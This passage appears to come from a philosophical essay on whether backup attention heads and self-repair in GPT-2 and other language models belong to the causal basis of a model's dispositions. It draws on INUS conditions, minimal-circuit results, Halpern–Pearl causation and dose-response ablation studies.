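Mackie used the idea in 1965 to define an INUS condition, "an *insufficient* but *non-redundant* part of an *unnecessary* but *sufficient* condition". Suppose a short circuit starts a house fire. The short circuit was not sufficient by itself, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. The three conditions were sufficient together, and the other two would not have been sufficient without the short circuit. But the three conditions were not necessary, because an overturned stove could have started a fire instead.

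A name mover fits this description. It needs the earlier heads, it is not redundant within its route, and the model can give the right answer by another route. A backup fits equally well, so being an INUS condition does not distinguish a primary component from a backup. Mackie also required that, for something to have been a cause on a particular occasion, no sufficient condition lacking it was present. This requirement works for the fire, because nobody overturned a stove, but when two complete routes are present in the same model, it rules out both.

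Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the notion of a minimal circuit precise and show that one system can have several. In their toy example, six components each compute a value from two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are 0 or 1. The system combines the values by XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. The components compute

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = 0

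Equal values cancel in pairs, so the output of the whole system is always x₂. Component v₁ alone is enough to produce x₂. Components v₂ and v₄ are also enough together, because their two copies of x₁ cancel, but neither is enough alone. Since v₃ can replace v₂ and v₅ can replace v₄, there are five minimal sufficient sets, one with a single member and four with two.

The example also shows that removing one component at a time can miss a smaller set that works. The set of v₁, v₂ and v₃ gives the right output and fails if it loses any one member, but if v₂ and v₃ are removed together, v₁ gives the right output by itself. Hadad and colleagues call such a set locally minimal. They reserve "subset-minimal" for a set that fails whenever one or more of its members are removed, and this stricter sense is the one that matters for counting bases.

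The two senses coincide if adding components never makes a working set fail, a condition that Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity. They prove that, under this condition, a simple search finds a subset-minimal circuit. The search starts with the whole network and goes through the components in order, discarding each one that the rest of the network doesn't need. It finds only one such circuit, and the order determines which. If two components are interchangeable, it discards the one it reaches first and keeps the other. Language models don't satisfy the condition in general. GPT-2's negative name movers lower the margin, so adding them to a set that barely works could make it fail.

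Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, found signs of such arbitrary choices in GPT-2 small. They sort the connections between components into AND gates, which need all their inputs, OR gates, which need only one, and ADDER gates, which sum their inputs. The usual search removes connections from a working model and tends to miss OR gates, because removing one input changes nothing while another remains. The opposite search runs the model on an altered prompt and restores connections one at a time. Restoring any one input switches an OR gate back on, so this search finds all its inputs, but it misses AND gates.

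Chen and colleagues repeated their searches 30 times from different random starting points and counted the connections on which the resulting circuits differed. On the name task, circuits of 1,000 connections from the usual search varied more than circuits from a method that combines both procedures. They differed from one another by about 22 more connections on average with one search algorithm, and by about 90 more with another. We would expect this variation if a behaviour has several minimal sufficient sets and the usual search keeps only one of them.

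The OR gates they found almost always joined components with the same function, while the AND gates usually joined components with different functions. This supports the comparison with the vial and the lighter, but the sorting of connections into gate types is approximate. A connection counts as part of an OR gate if the restoring search finds it and the removing search does not, so an additive connection can be put in the wrong group if the two searches keep different numbers of connections. ADDER gates contributed considerably more to the output than either of the other types, so pure alternatives account for only a limited part of what the circuit does.

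### Why a backup belongs to the circuit

Wang and colleagues imagined a model with two identical chains of components, C₁ and C₂, running in parallel, where the output is right if either chain works. They wanted their criteria for a good circuit to require both chains. C₁ reproduces the model's behaviour without C₂, but an account that mentions only C₁ leaves out half of what the model computes.

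Their criteria deal with this by testing the circuit under further ablations. Let M be the whole model, C the proposed circuit, and F(S) the average logit margin when everything outside a set S is ablated. C∖K means C without the components in K.

Completeness: for every K inside C, the size of F(C∖K) − F(M∖K) is small.

A circuit C is minimal if, for every component v in C, there is a set K of other components in C for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

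A complete circuit therefore has to keep behaving like the model when the same set of components, K, is removed from both. C₁ alone fails this test because, if K is all of C₁, the circuit is left empty while the model still has C₂ and gives the right answer. C₁ and C₂ together pass. They are also minimal in Wang and colleagues' sense, which requires only that each component matter after *some* other ablation. Once C₂ is removed, removing any component of C₁ destroys the behaviour, and vice versa.

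By these criteria, primary and backup components belong to one circuit, although that circuit is not a minimal sufficient set. Hadad and colleagues' subset-minimality would exclude one of the two chains because it requires every part to be needed while the rest of the circuit is intact. Wang and colleagues' minimality keeps both because it only requires that a part would be needed if some other parts were lost.

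Wang and colleagues compared their GPT-2 circuit with a simpler version that had no backups and no negative name movers. Without further damage, the simpler circuit's margin was within 0.1 of the whole model's, while the full circuit's fell short by 0.46, so the backups did not make the circuit more accurate. But when the researchers ablated random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, the full circuit stayed close to the model, while the simpler circuit did much worse. The full circuit did badly only when they searched for the most damaging sets head by head. The worst of these sets produced a gap of 3.09 between the full circuit and the model, or 87% of the original margin. The simpler circuit had similarly large gaps under this search.

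Every head in the full circuit also passed the minimality test, but the threshold was low. After a suitable ablation, each head changed the margin by at least 1% of the margin's original size, and the backups had the smallest effects.

This is good evidence that an account of how GPT-2 behaves *under ablation* must include the backups, but weaker evidence that the backups belong to the basis of its ordinary behaviour. Wang and colleagues say they include both chains because the model uses both. This is true in their example, since the chains run in parallel, but their formulas don't require the model to use both. A chain that stayed inactive until the other failed would pass the same tests.

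### A test with three components

A system with three components is enough to compare the views. Let U be the part that detects the repeated name, A the primary component and B the backup. The system gives the right name if it has U and at least one of the others:

right name = U AND (A OR B)

There are two minimal sufficient sets, {U, A} and {U, B}. The table shows what each view implies as components disappear.

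| | Intact | A removed | A and B removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right name? | yes | yes | no |
| Several bases | {U, A} and {U, B} | {U, B} | none |
| Disjunctive basis: U with A or B | present | present | absent |
| Assembly: U, A and B | present | absent | absent |

Counting two bases explains the middle column simply, since the system loses one basis and keeps the other. The disjunctive basis also matches the behaviour exactly, though by repeating the formula for when the right name appears. The assembly is the hardest to defend, because its absence makes no difference to the answer. Its defenders can say that {U, B} becomes the basis once A has gone. This is not absurd, because what a property would cause can depend on what else is present. But it means accepting that {U, B}, which the system had all along, can be a whole basis.

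The table would be the same whether B works alongside A or does nothing until A fails. If only working components can belong to a basis, we cannot tell from the formula which components are working.

Real heads also make partial contributions, so whether a set is sufficient depends on how large a margin one requires. The ablations in *Conditional Co-Ablation* provide figures for GPT-2 small, where A is the three name movers, B is the eight backups and U is the rest of the model.

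| Parts present | Average logit margin |
|---|---|
| U, A and B | 2.57 |
| U and B | 2.29 |
| U and A | 2.27 |
| U alone | 1.27 |

Suppose the manifestation is an average margin of at least 2. Then {U, A} and {U, B} are each sufficient and U alone is not, as in the formula. If the required margin is 2.4, neither pair is sufficient. The only sufficient set is {U, A, B}, so the backups are a necessary part of a single basis. If the required margin is 1, U alone is sufficient and neither group of heads is needed.

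The disposition as originally described was to score the right name above the wrong one, which requires only a margin above zero. U alone achieves this on average. But the model's accuracy without the eleven heads was 71%, so U is not enough on some prompts. The number of bases therefore depends on both the prompts and the margin. We have to specify the manifestation exactly before we can ask whether GPT-2's disposition has one basis or several.

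### Two dispositions instead of one

We may be able to keep what is right in both views by distinguishing the disposition to give the right name from the disposition to give it even after damage. An undamaged model can have both dispositions, which have the same manifestation but different stimuli. The first needs only a prompt, while the second also needs the loss of some component.

In the three-component system, the disposition to give the right name after losing A has only one minimal sufficient set, {U, B}, so the backup is indispensable to it. A different disposition is to give the right name whichever one of A and B is lost. This requires B in case A is lost and A in case B is lost, so its only minimal sufficient set is the whole system, {U, A, B}. The backup is therefore essential to the basis of this robust behaviour, although it looked superfluous in the basis of the ordinary behaviour.

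That would explain why Wang and colleagues' criteria favour one large circuit. The completeness criterion compares the circuit with the model under every possible set of ablations inside the circuit, so a circuit that passes must account for the model's behaviour when components are ablated as well as for its ordinary answers.

Lewis would not have objected to the extra dispositions. He discusses whether a poison is disposed to kill if someone swallows it, or only if someone swallows it without the antidote. He suggests that even philosophers who prefer the simpler description will want to grant the poison the more qualified disposition as well. Someone who agrees with Paterson that the manifestation alone fixes the disposition would have to reject the distinction, because the manifestation is the same with or without damage. The definition used here allows the distinction because it mentions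 the stimulus. It does produce a long list of dispositions, one for every kind of damage a model could survive, but this is no more of a problem than the many different blows a glass could survive.

The distinction leaves open whether {U, B} is a second basis for the ordinary disposition. In an undamaged system, {U, B} is as sufficient for the right name as {U, A}. The ordinary disposition does not need the backup, but anyone who says that only the robust one does must also deny that {U, B} is a second basis for the ordinary one. Sufficiency gives no reason to deny this, so the reason would have to come from the other half of the 1982 definition, which requires a basis to be causally operative. GPT-2's backups do not clearly fail that requirement, since ablating them lowers the margin by 0.30 even while the name movers are working.

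## The view that only the working mechanism is the basis

The 1982 definition requires a causal basis to be operative as well as sufficient, and a backup that does nothing in the intact model is not operative. A hospital that runs on mains electricity may have a diesel generator that starts only in a power cut. When a nurse switches on a lamp on an ordinary day, the mains power it. The generator could have powered the lamp, but it is off, so it is not part of the explanation of why the lamp came on. By the same reasoning, the basis of a model's behaviour is the mechanism that actually produces it. An idle backup is at most a potential basis, and would become the basis if the primary components stopped working.

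Other definitions fit this view. McKitrick takes the causal basis of a glass's fragility to be the properties of the glass that are causally efficacious for shattering, and Paterson describes a basis as an object's causally efficacious properties. Neither mentions properties that would be efficacious only if others were missing. Requiring causal efficacy also keeps irrelevant parts out of a basis, which requiring only sufficiency would not do.

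"Operative" has to mean that the property would cause the response if the stimulus occurred and the object were otherwise as it is. It cannot mean "operating now", because an unstruck glass is fragile although nothing is breaking it. A model that nobody is running therefore still has a basis for naming Mary, namely the components that would produce her name if someone entered the prompt.

On this view, ablating the primary components replaces the disposition's basis with the route through the backup. The disposition remains, because the model still gives the right name in response to the same prompts. Someone who identifies a disposition with its basis would instead have to say that the model lost one disposition and acquired another with the same stimulus and manifestation.

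Applying this view requires a way to tell which components are operative. An obvious test, removing a component to see whether the behaviour stops, fails exactly when there is a backup, because the backup can keep the behaviour going.

### Pre-emption and overdetermination

Under the but-for test used in law, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses a standard example to show how this test fails. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and both have perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it, so by the but-for test her throw was not a cause, even though her rock broke the bottle. This is a case of pre-emption, in which one cause acts and a second, which would have acted without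 the first, does not.

The test also fails when both causes act. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, imagine two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest. Both matches start fires, and either alone would have burned down the whole forest. In this case of overdetermination, the forest would have burned without the first arsonist and also without the second, so the but-for test implies that neither caused the fire.

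Measuring a component's total effect by ablation amounts to applying the but-for test. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that this systematically misses redundant causes. In one example, two neurons each push a third close to its maximum. When both are active, ablating either one changes little, so a researcher might conclude that neither matters. Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as pre-emption, and notes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

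Mueller also expects single ablations to find the primary component in a case of pre-emption and miss only the backup. That seems too optimistic, because if the backup compensates fully, ablating the primary component leaves the output unchanged, just as the bottle still shatters if Suzy doesn't throw. Wang and colleagues found GPT-2's name movers by path patching, which holds the other heads fixed, rather than by simple ablation.

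### The Halpern–Pearl test

Halpern and Pearl improve on the but-for test by asking whether the outcome depends on the suspected cause when certain other facts are held fixed. Their earlier definitions allowed those facts to differ from what actually happened. For example, if we suppose that Billy did not throw, the bottle's shattering depends on Suzy's throw. But the shattering also depends on Billy's throw if we suppose that Suzy did not throw, so the definitions needed a further condition to prevent his throw from counting as a cause too.

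Halpern's 2015 version allows other facts to be held only as they actually were. His reason is that when we argue that Suzy broke the bottle, we point to what happened: her rock hit it and Billy's did not. In this version, X = x is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions, where X can be one variable or several together:

1. X = x and the outcome both actually occurred.
2. For some set W of other variables, if W keeps its actual values and X takes a different value, the outcome does not occur.
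3. No smaller part of X = x meets both of these conditions.

If W is empty, condition 2 is just the but-for test.

The simplest system with a backup has three variables. P is 1 if the primary acts, B is 1 if the backup acts, and A is 1 if the system gives the right answer. They obey two equations:

B = 1 if P = 0, and otherwise B = 0

A = 1 if P = 1 or B = 1, and otherwise A = 0

| | P | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
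| Intact system | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Primary removed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Primary removed, backup held inactive | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle row is the but-for test, which the primary fails because the backup starts up. In the last row, B stays at 0, its value in the intact system, and the system no longer gives the right answer. The primary's activity is therefore a cause of the answer.

The backup's acting cannot be a cause in the intact system, since the backup did not act. Its *presence* is also neither a cause nor part of one. To show this, we can add a variable K that is 1 if the backup is present, so that B = 1 only when K = 1 and P = 0. While the primary is acting, changing K to 0 makes no difference to the answer, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values. Changing both P and K to 0 does stop the system from producing the answer, but P is already a cause by itself, so condition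 3 excludes the pair.

Overdetermination gives a different result. Suppose that P and Q both act, each regardless of the other, and either is enough to produce the answer. If we remove P and hold Q at 1, the model still gives the answer, so P alone is not a cause in the 2015 version. The model stops giving the answer only if we remove both, so P and Q together are the cause and each is *part* of a cause. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in this sense.

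The test also supports the claim that ablation replaces the basis. Once the primary is gone, the answer depends on the backup, so the backup's acting passes even the but-for test. The ablation caused the backup to act, but it does not count as a cause of the right answer, because the system would have given the same answer without the ablation. Mueller illustrates how a cause of a cause can fail to be a cause of the final effect with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but it would be odd to say that the boulder saved the hiker.

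The results depend on which variables one includes. If the story of the bottle has variables only for the two throws and the shattering, it has the same structure as the story of the arsonists, and Suzy and Billy have the same causal status. To distinguish them, one must add variables for whose rock hits. Researchers can record the output of every component in a language model. This gives them the necessary detail, but they still have to decide whether a head, a group of heads or a whole layer counts as one variable.

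There is no consensus on the definition of causation. Halpern knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the right one, and aims only to show that his is useful. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) objects to where the Halpern–Pearl theory draws the line between preemption and overdetermination. It defines overdetermination as any case in which something is a cause under a theory but fails the but-for test, which would include a primary mechanism with an idle backup. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses Halpern's 2015 definition, but also describes later refinements by Beckers, who requires a cause to be a necessary element of a set that suffices for the outcome. This requirement brings the theory close to the minimal sufficient sets discussed earlier.

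### Freezing the backups in a real model

In the rock-throwing example, we can only imagine a world in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock still doesn't hit the bottle. In a language model, researchers can create the corresponding state by ablating the primary mechanism and holding the backup's output at its value from the intact run. McGrath and colleagues suggested that Halpern's theory might settle which part of a self-repairing model is responsible for an output. They did not apply the theory, but their measure of direct effect is the Halpern–Pearl test with every other component held fixed.

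The test requires a definite outcome, so suppose that for GPT-2 small the outcome is an average logit margin of at least 2. In the experiments from *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the margin was still 2.29 without the name movers, so they fail the but-for test. With the eight backups also frozen, the margin was about 1.72, so the name movers count as a cause of the outcome.

If the outcome is simply that the right name scores higher, freezing eight heads is not enough, because 1.72 is still well above zero. But the test allows us to hold all the other components fixed as well. The name movers' own output supplied 2.52 of the 2.57, so without it, and with nothing else responding, only 0.05 would remain. The name movers thus count as a cause for almost any margin one might require. (These figures are averages, whereas the test concerns single occasions. An average of 0.05 presumably covers many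 prompts on which the wrong name would score higher.)

In his 1973 article "Causation", Lewis reached the same verdict on pre-emption with a different argument. He considered an intermediate event between the pre-empting cause and its effect. If this event had been missing while the pre-empting cause still interfered with the backup, the effect would not have occurred. The effect therefore depends on the intermediate event, which in turn depends on the pre-empting cause. For Lewis, such a chain of dependence is enough for causation.

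Path patching creates almost exactly the situation Lewis imagined. The later heads still receive the name mover's ordinary output, so the signal that restrains the backups is still present and their behavior does not change.

### Degrees of responsibility

A test that gives only "cause" or "not a cause" cannot express how much an outcome depended on one contributor among many. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore add a number to the original Halpern–Pearl definition:

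degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on the cause. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any single vote became decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each of the winner's voters has a degree of 1. In the earlier rope example, where any six of the ten strands can hold the load, four other strands would have to break before a given strand became critical, so each has a degree of 1/5.

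When two components both act and either is enough to produce the answer, the answer depends on one only after the other is removed, so each has a degree of 1/2. In pre-emption, we can hold the backup at its actual, inactive value, and the answer then depends on the primary without any further change. So k is 0 and the primary has a degree of 1.

Chockler and Halpern have a reservation about this last value, because it relies on a situation in which Suzy does not throw and Billy throws but misses, although his aim is supposed to be perfect. If we rule out such situations, we have to suppose that Billy does not throw. That is one change, so Suzy's degree drops to 1/2. The paper's introduction gives Suzy only this lower value and gives Billy 0.

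| | Primary (Suzy) | Second component (Billy) |
|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Pre-emption, backup held inactive | 1 | 0 |
| Pre-emption, that situation ruled out | 1/2 | 0 |

The same doubt arises for a language model. The model's weights make the backup activate when the primary is gone, so the backup would never stay inactive unless an experimenter intervened. Whether to allow that state depends on what the degree of responsibility is used for. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to measure fault tolerance, since a component with a degree of 1 should be one whose failure is critical. For that purpose, the primary's degree should be 1/2, because the system survives its loss. A degree of 1 is more apt for identifying which component produced the answer. The view that only the working mechanism is the basis does not depend on this choice, because the idle backup has a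 degree of 0 either way.

### Does the primary mask the backup?

An idle backup may still have a disposition of its own. GPT-2's backup heads can copy a name, and they copy it more strongly when the name movers are removed. One might describe the name movers' output as masking this disposition, just as packing material masks a glass's fragility by keeping it from breaking.

The term "mask" comes from Mark Johnston. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alexander Bird's "antidotes" are masks that arrive at the last minute, as when someone swallows a poison and a doctor gives them something that prevents their death without altering the poison's disposition to kill. A fink, an idea due to C. B. Martin, instead adds or removes the disposition itself when the stimulus arrives. For example, a fuse makes a live wire dead when a conductor touches it. Lewis designed his analysis to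 deal with finks by asking what would happen if the object *kept* the relevant property for long enough. This does not help with antidotes, because the poison keeps its chemical properties and the person survives anyway.

The name movers are not a fink, because neither they nor their ablation changes the backup heads' weights. A backup head would respond to a given input in the same way before and after the ablation. Ablation changes only the input the head receives, so the head acquires no new disposition.

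Whether the name movers are a mask depends on how we describe the stimulus. If the stimulus is the prompt, they are a mask, because the prompt occurs in the intact model, the backup has all the weights it needs, and the name movers' output prevents it from copying the name at full strength. But a head computes its output from the residual stream. If the stimulus is a stream that contains the names without the name movers' signal, it never occurs in the intact model, so there is nothing to mask. The second description suits a single head better, because it covers the head's behavior before and after the ablation with one rule. Similarly, the mains supply doesn't mask the hospital generator's disposition to start in a power cut, because there has been no power cut.

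The whole model raises a further difficulty because the name movers are inside it, whereas packing material is outside the glass and an antidote is outside the poison. Philosophers disagree about whether a mask or a fink can be intrinsic, meaning part of the object whose disposition it blocks. Sungho Choi has argued that it cannot, because an object whose own make-up would prevent the manifestation does not have the disposition. Randolph Clarke and Lauren Ashwell have defended intrinsic masks and finks. One might side with Choi after considering an appliance with a built-in fuse. We might say that the wire inside is disposed to overheat, but we would hardly say that the appliance is.

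On either view, GPT-2's ordinary disposition to give the right name is unmasked, since the intact model gives the right name. The dispute is about a narrower disposition, to give the right name *through the backups at full strength*. If Choi is right, the intact model lacks this disposition and acquires it by losing the name movers, as an appliance could become disposed to overheat by losing its fuse. If Clarke and Ashwell are right, the model may have had it all along. The dispute does not arise for the backup head considered by itself, because the name movers are outside it.

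### Backups that are not idle

The main objection to treating the backup as a merely potential basis is that real backups are seldom idle. In the intact GPT-2, the backups already add 0.57 to the margin, compared with 2.52 from the name movers. The backups therefore differ both from Billy, whose rock never touches the bottle, and from a second arsonist whose fire is as big as the first. Mueller suspects that this is usual in neural networks, where several causes of one effect are seldom truly redundant and tend to make measurable contributions that add up.

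Under the Halpern–Pearl test, whether such backups are "operative" depends on the margin required. Removing their 0.57 and holding everything else fixed leaves a margin of 2.00, so the backups count as a cause of a margin of at least 2.2, as the name movers do. If the required margin is 1.5, only the name movers count as a cause when the test is applied this way. The backups might still qualify as part of a larger cause, since several small contributors can count together even if none is decisive alone, as with votes in an election.

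A defender can reply that being operative is a matter of degree and concerns what a component does in the intact model, not everything it could do. Of the 1.68 that the backups contribute after the ablation, 0.57 is already present in the intact model and so belongs to the working mechanism. The remaining 1.11 appears only when the name movers are gone, and the name movers pre-empt only this response. The freezing experiment separates the same two parts, since it blocks only the increase.

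This is a good reply, but it weakens the claim that ablation replaces the basis. A basis is a property of the model, and for a backup head, that property is its weights. The same weights determine what the head adds before and after ablation, so we cannot assign some of them to the basis and treat the rest as a reserve. If the head is slightly operative before ablation, its weights are already a minor part of the basis. In that case, ablation in GPT-2 removes the largest part of the basis, and the smaller parts contribute more.

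On this view, the backups belong to the basis because they now add 0.57, not because they form one assembly with the primary. If they added nothing, they would be only a potential basis, and ablating the primary would fully replace one basis with another.

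## The view that there is no backup, only opposition released

The views considered so far assume that GPT-2 has a backup and disagree about whether it belongs to the causal basis. Some interpretability research casts doubt on whether there is a backup at all. Erasure, in which a later component partly cancels what an earlier one writes, produces self-repair although nothing takes over the ablated component's work. The deflationary view holds that self-repair is generally of this kind, and that the apparent backup was a constant influence in the intact model that the ablation only made visible.

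Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models repaired themselves intentionally. They then found that some self-repair is a side effect of how models rescale the residual stream, and suggested that many other cases might also be uninteresting consequences of putting a model into a state it never normally reaches.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Earlier studies had found self-repair by testing narrow sets of prompts or ablating whole layers. Rushing and Nanda ablated one attention head at a time on the Pile, the large collection of text used to train the Pythia models. They ran the Pythia models and two sizes of GPT-2 on a million tokens, and larger models such as Llama-7B on smaller samples. Any one head matters on only a few tokens, so they mostly looked at the 2% of tokens where that head's direct effect was largest.

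Many heads in the later layers of these models showed self-repair, but the repair was incomplete. On average across all the text, ablating one of these heads still slightly lowered the score of the correct token.

Two heads in Pythia-410M showed clear repair on average, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. On some tokens the repair was larger than the head's direct effect, so the model scored the right token higher without the head. A third head often had a large direct effect, but the size of that effect did not predict how much the score would change when the head was ablated. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation and follows no simple rules. They identified two mechanisms that contribute to it, neither of which requires a spare component.

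### Repair by rescaling

The first mechanism is the division that the model applies to the residual stream before computing the logits (LayerNorm). A head in the last layer of a Pythia model shows its effect in isolation. In these models the attention heads and the MLP of a layer run in parallel, so no component comes after such a head and could respond to its loss. Let S be the divisor in the intact run and S′ the divisor after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda derive

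change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and the ablation shrinks the divisor so that S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is then +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The formula for self-repair gives 0.19, even though every other component's output is unchanged.

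The divisor usually shrinks because it reflects the length of the residual stream. When a head strongly predicts the right token, other components are probably predicting it too, so their outputs point in similar directions. Removing one output shortens the sum, and a replacement from an unrelated text is unlikely to lengthen it again.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and models. They computed this figure only on the top 2% of tokens and capped values to between 0% and 100%, because the uncapped percentages were too extreme to interpret. They recommend treating it as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than as a precise measurement. Their discussion also describes the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

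### Neurons that stop subtracting

The second mechanism depends on erasure, in which a later component cancels a signal. When an ablation removes that signal, the component subtracts less, an effect Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. McGrath and colleagues had already observed erasure by whole MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda looked for it in single neurons.

In Pythia-160M, one experiment ablated head 10.11, which comes just before the final MLP layer, and selected the tokens on which that layer repaired the most. For each token, the neuron that repaired the most usually lowered the right token's score in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole nearly always raised the score. Measuring only the layer would therefore have suggested that a part already supporting the answer had increased its support, when the largest single change usually came from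 a neuron that had reduced its opposition.

A few neurons can account for a lot of repair. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Llama-7B, a single one of the final layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases they examined.

Anti-erasure is only part of the explanation. Around 40% of the neurons in the final layer changed by small amounts that partly cancelled out. In Llama-7B, typically only the top repairing neuron was an eraser, while in the other three models most of the top repairing neurons were. The repairing neurons also varied with the prompt. After head 10.11 was ablated, no neuron was among the ten largest repairers on more than 16% of the selected tokens.

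### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation. They note that an ablation tests a component at only one new value, so it may not distinguish a component that switches on when another fails from one that always responds in proportion to the other's signal. Telling them apart requires varying the signal by degrees.

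They did this in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The task was to classify statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted (a pair might give the same athlete two different sports). For each model, the researchers kept only the pairs it classified correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs. They measured the model's answer as the average score of words such as "true" minus that of words such as "false", with the sign reversed for false statements.

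Much of the verdict depended on one neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core. Setting them to their values on the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the margin.

The researchers then set the core to intermediate values, which they express as a dose λ:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the value the experimenter gives the neuron, m is the midpoint of its normal values on the two statements, and Δ is its normal value on the partner statement minus its normal value on the current one. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value. At λ = 0 it has the same value for both statements, so it carries no information about which is true. At λ = −1 it has the partner's value and pushes the model towards the wrong verdict.

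Suppose that a neuron's value is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Then m is 2, and on the true statement Δ is −2. Zero ablation sets v to 0, which is a dose of −2. This gives the model a stronger signal of falsity than the false statement would, rather than removing the neuron's signal. On the false statement Δ is +2, so the same ablation is a dose of +2 and strengthens the correct signal.

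The other standard ablations have similar problems. Mean ablation gives a dose of about 0 on average if the reference texts contain equal numbers of true and false statements. But the formula divides by Δ, so the dose can be large when the neuron's two values for a pair are close together, and in these experiments its absolute value reached 5.1. Resample ablation with texts from the same task gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on whether the replacement comes from a true or a false statement.

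This could explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda found, because a component with a fixed response would seem to repair different amounts at different doses. It doesn't obviously explain why different neurons did the repairing on different prompts.

### A constant slope

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much other units in the model contributed to the right verdict. Most of these units were single neurons, and the rest were small parts of attention heads or MLP layers. To measure a unit's contribution, they replaced its activation with the one it would have on the partner statement in a model whose core had received the same dose. The fall in the margin is the unit's contribution, E. A negative E means that the unit was working against the right verdict. Over the range from λ = −1 to λ = 1, they describe the contribution as a straight line:

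E(λ) = own + γλ

The intercept, own, is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal. The slope, γ, is how much the contribution changes as the core's signal grows. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit a counterweight if its slope is negative, so that it contributes more as the signal is withdrawn, and a relay if its slope is positive, so that it contributes less.

The researchers used only the weights to select units that promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake". Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, a ratio that they say is specific to units selected in this way. They also examined a few counterweights from each model as it was before instruction tuning. These units again contributed more as the core's signal was withdrawn, so their response does not seem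 to come from instruction tuning.

The researchers fitted each line to three doses (1, 0 and −1) and used it to predict contributions at ½ and −½. The predictions explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. This is good evidence against a threshold in the units they tested, because a unit that stayed at rest until the signal was almost gone and then switched on would not produce such a line.

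It is weaker evidence that the response is exactly straight. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that, by a standard measure of error, a quadratic curve fitted the held-out results about six times better than a straight line, and joining the neighbouring measurements did about four times better. The curvature was small, and allowing for it changed the slopes by less than their standard errors. Beyond λ = −1, most responses level off and the law no longer holds.

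The weights also partly predict the slopes. For each unit, the researchers compared the direction in which the core writes to the residual stream with the directions from which the unit reads. Units with a better match, relative to 2,000 random readers in the same layer, tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. But the match predicts only the order of the slopes' sizes, not their signs, so it cannot distinguish a counterweight from a relay. It also predicts a unit's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope, and contribution and slope are hard to separate.

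From these results Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of a constant opposition. This is consistent with the behaviour of the most prominent counterweights, even though they support the right verdict at some doses. In Qwen, for example, one neuron's contribution, summed over the true and false statements, goes from −5.7 in the intact model to +8.7 at the largest dose. At that dose the core pushes hard towards the *wrong* verdict, so a unit that always opposes the core supports the right one. An ordinary ablation gives the core the same value on both statements, so under the linear law it could not produce this reversal.

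### Why the slope does not settle the question

A negative slope means that a unit's contribution rises when the core's signal disappears, but it does not determine where the contribution starts or ends. In the intact model λ is 1, so the unit contributes own + γ, and when the signal is removed it contributes own.

A unit with a slope of −1 is a counterweight whether own is 0 or 1. If own is 0, removing the core changes the unit's contribution from −1 to 0. The unit stops opposing the right verdict, which is opposition released. If own is 1, the contribution changes from 0 to 1. This unit was not opposing anything, and it now supports the verdict in the core's absence, which is what people ordinarily mean by a backup.

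A room with a heat lamp and a thermostat is a useful comparison. As the lamp gives out more heat, the thermostat makes a radiator give out less or an air conditioner remove more. In both cases, switching off the lamp cools the room by less than expected, but the radiator does this by giving out more heat, while the air conditioner only removes less.

The fitted values that Ahmad and colleagues publish include both kinds of unit:

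| Unit | own | γ | Contribution in the intact model | Contribution with the signal removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition released (invented) | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Backup (invented) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron 13033, layer 27 of Qwen | −1.790 | −1.162 | −2.952 | −1.790 |
| Neuron 4907, layer 24 of Mistral | 0.095 | −0.093 | 0.002 | 0.095 |

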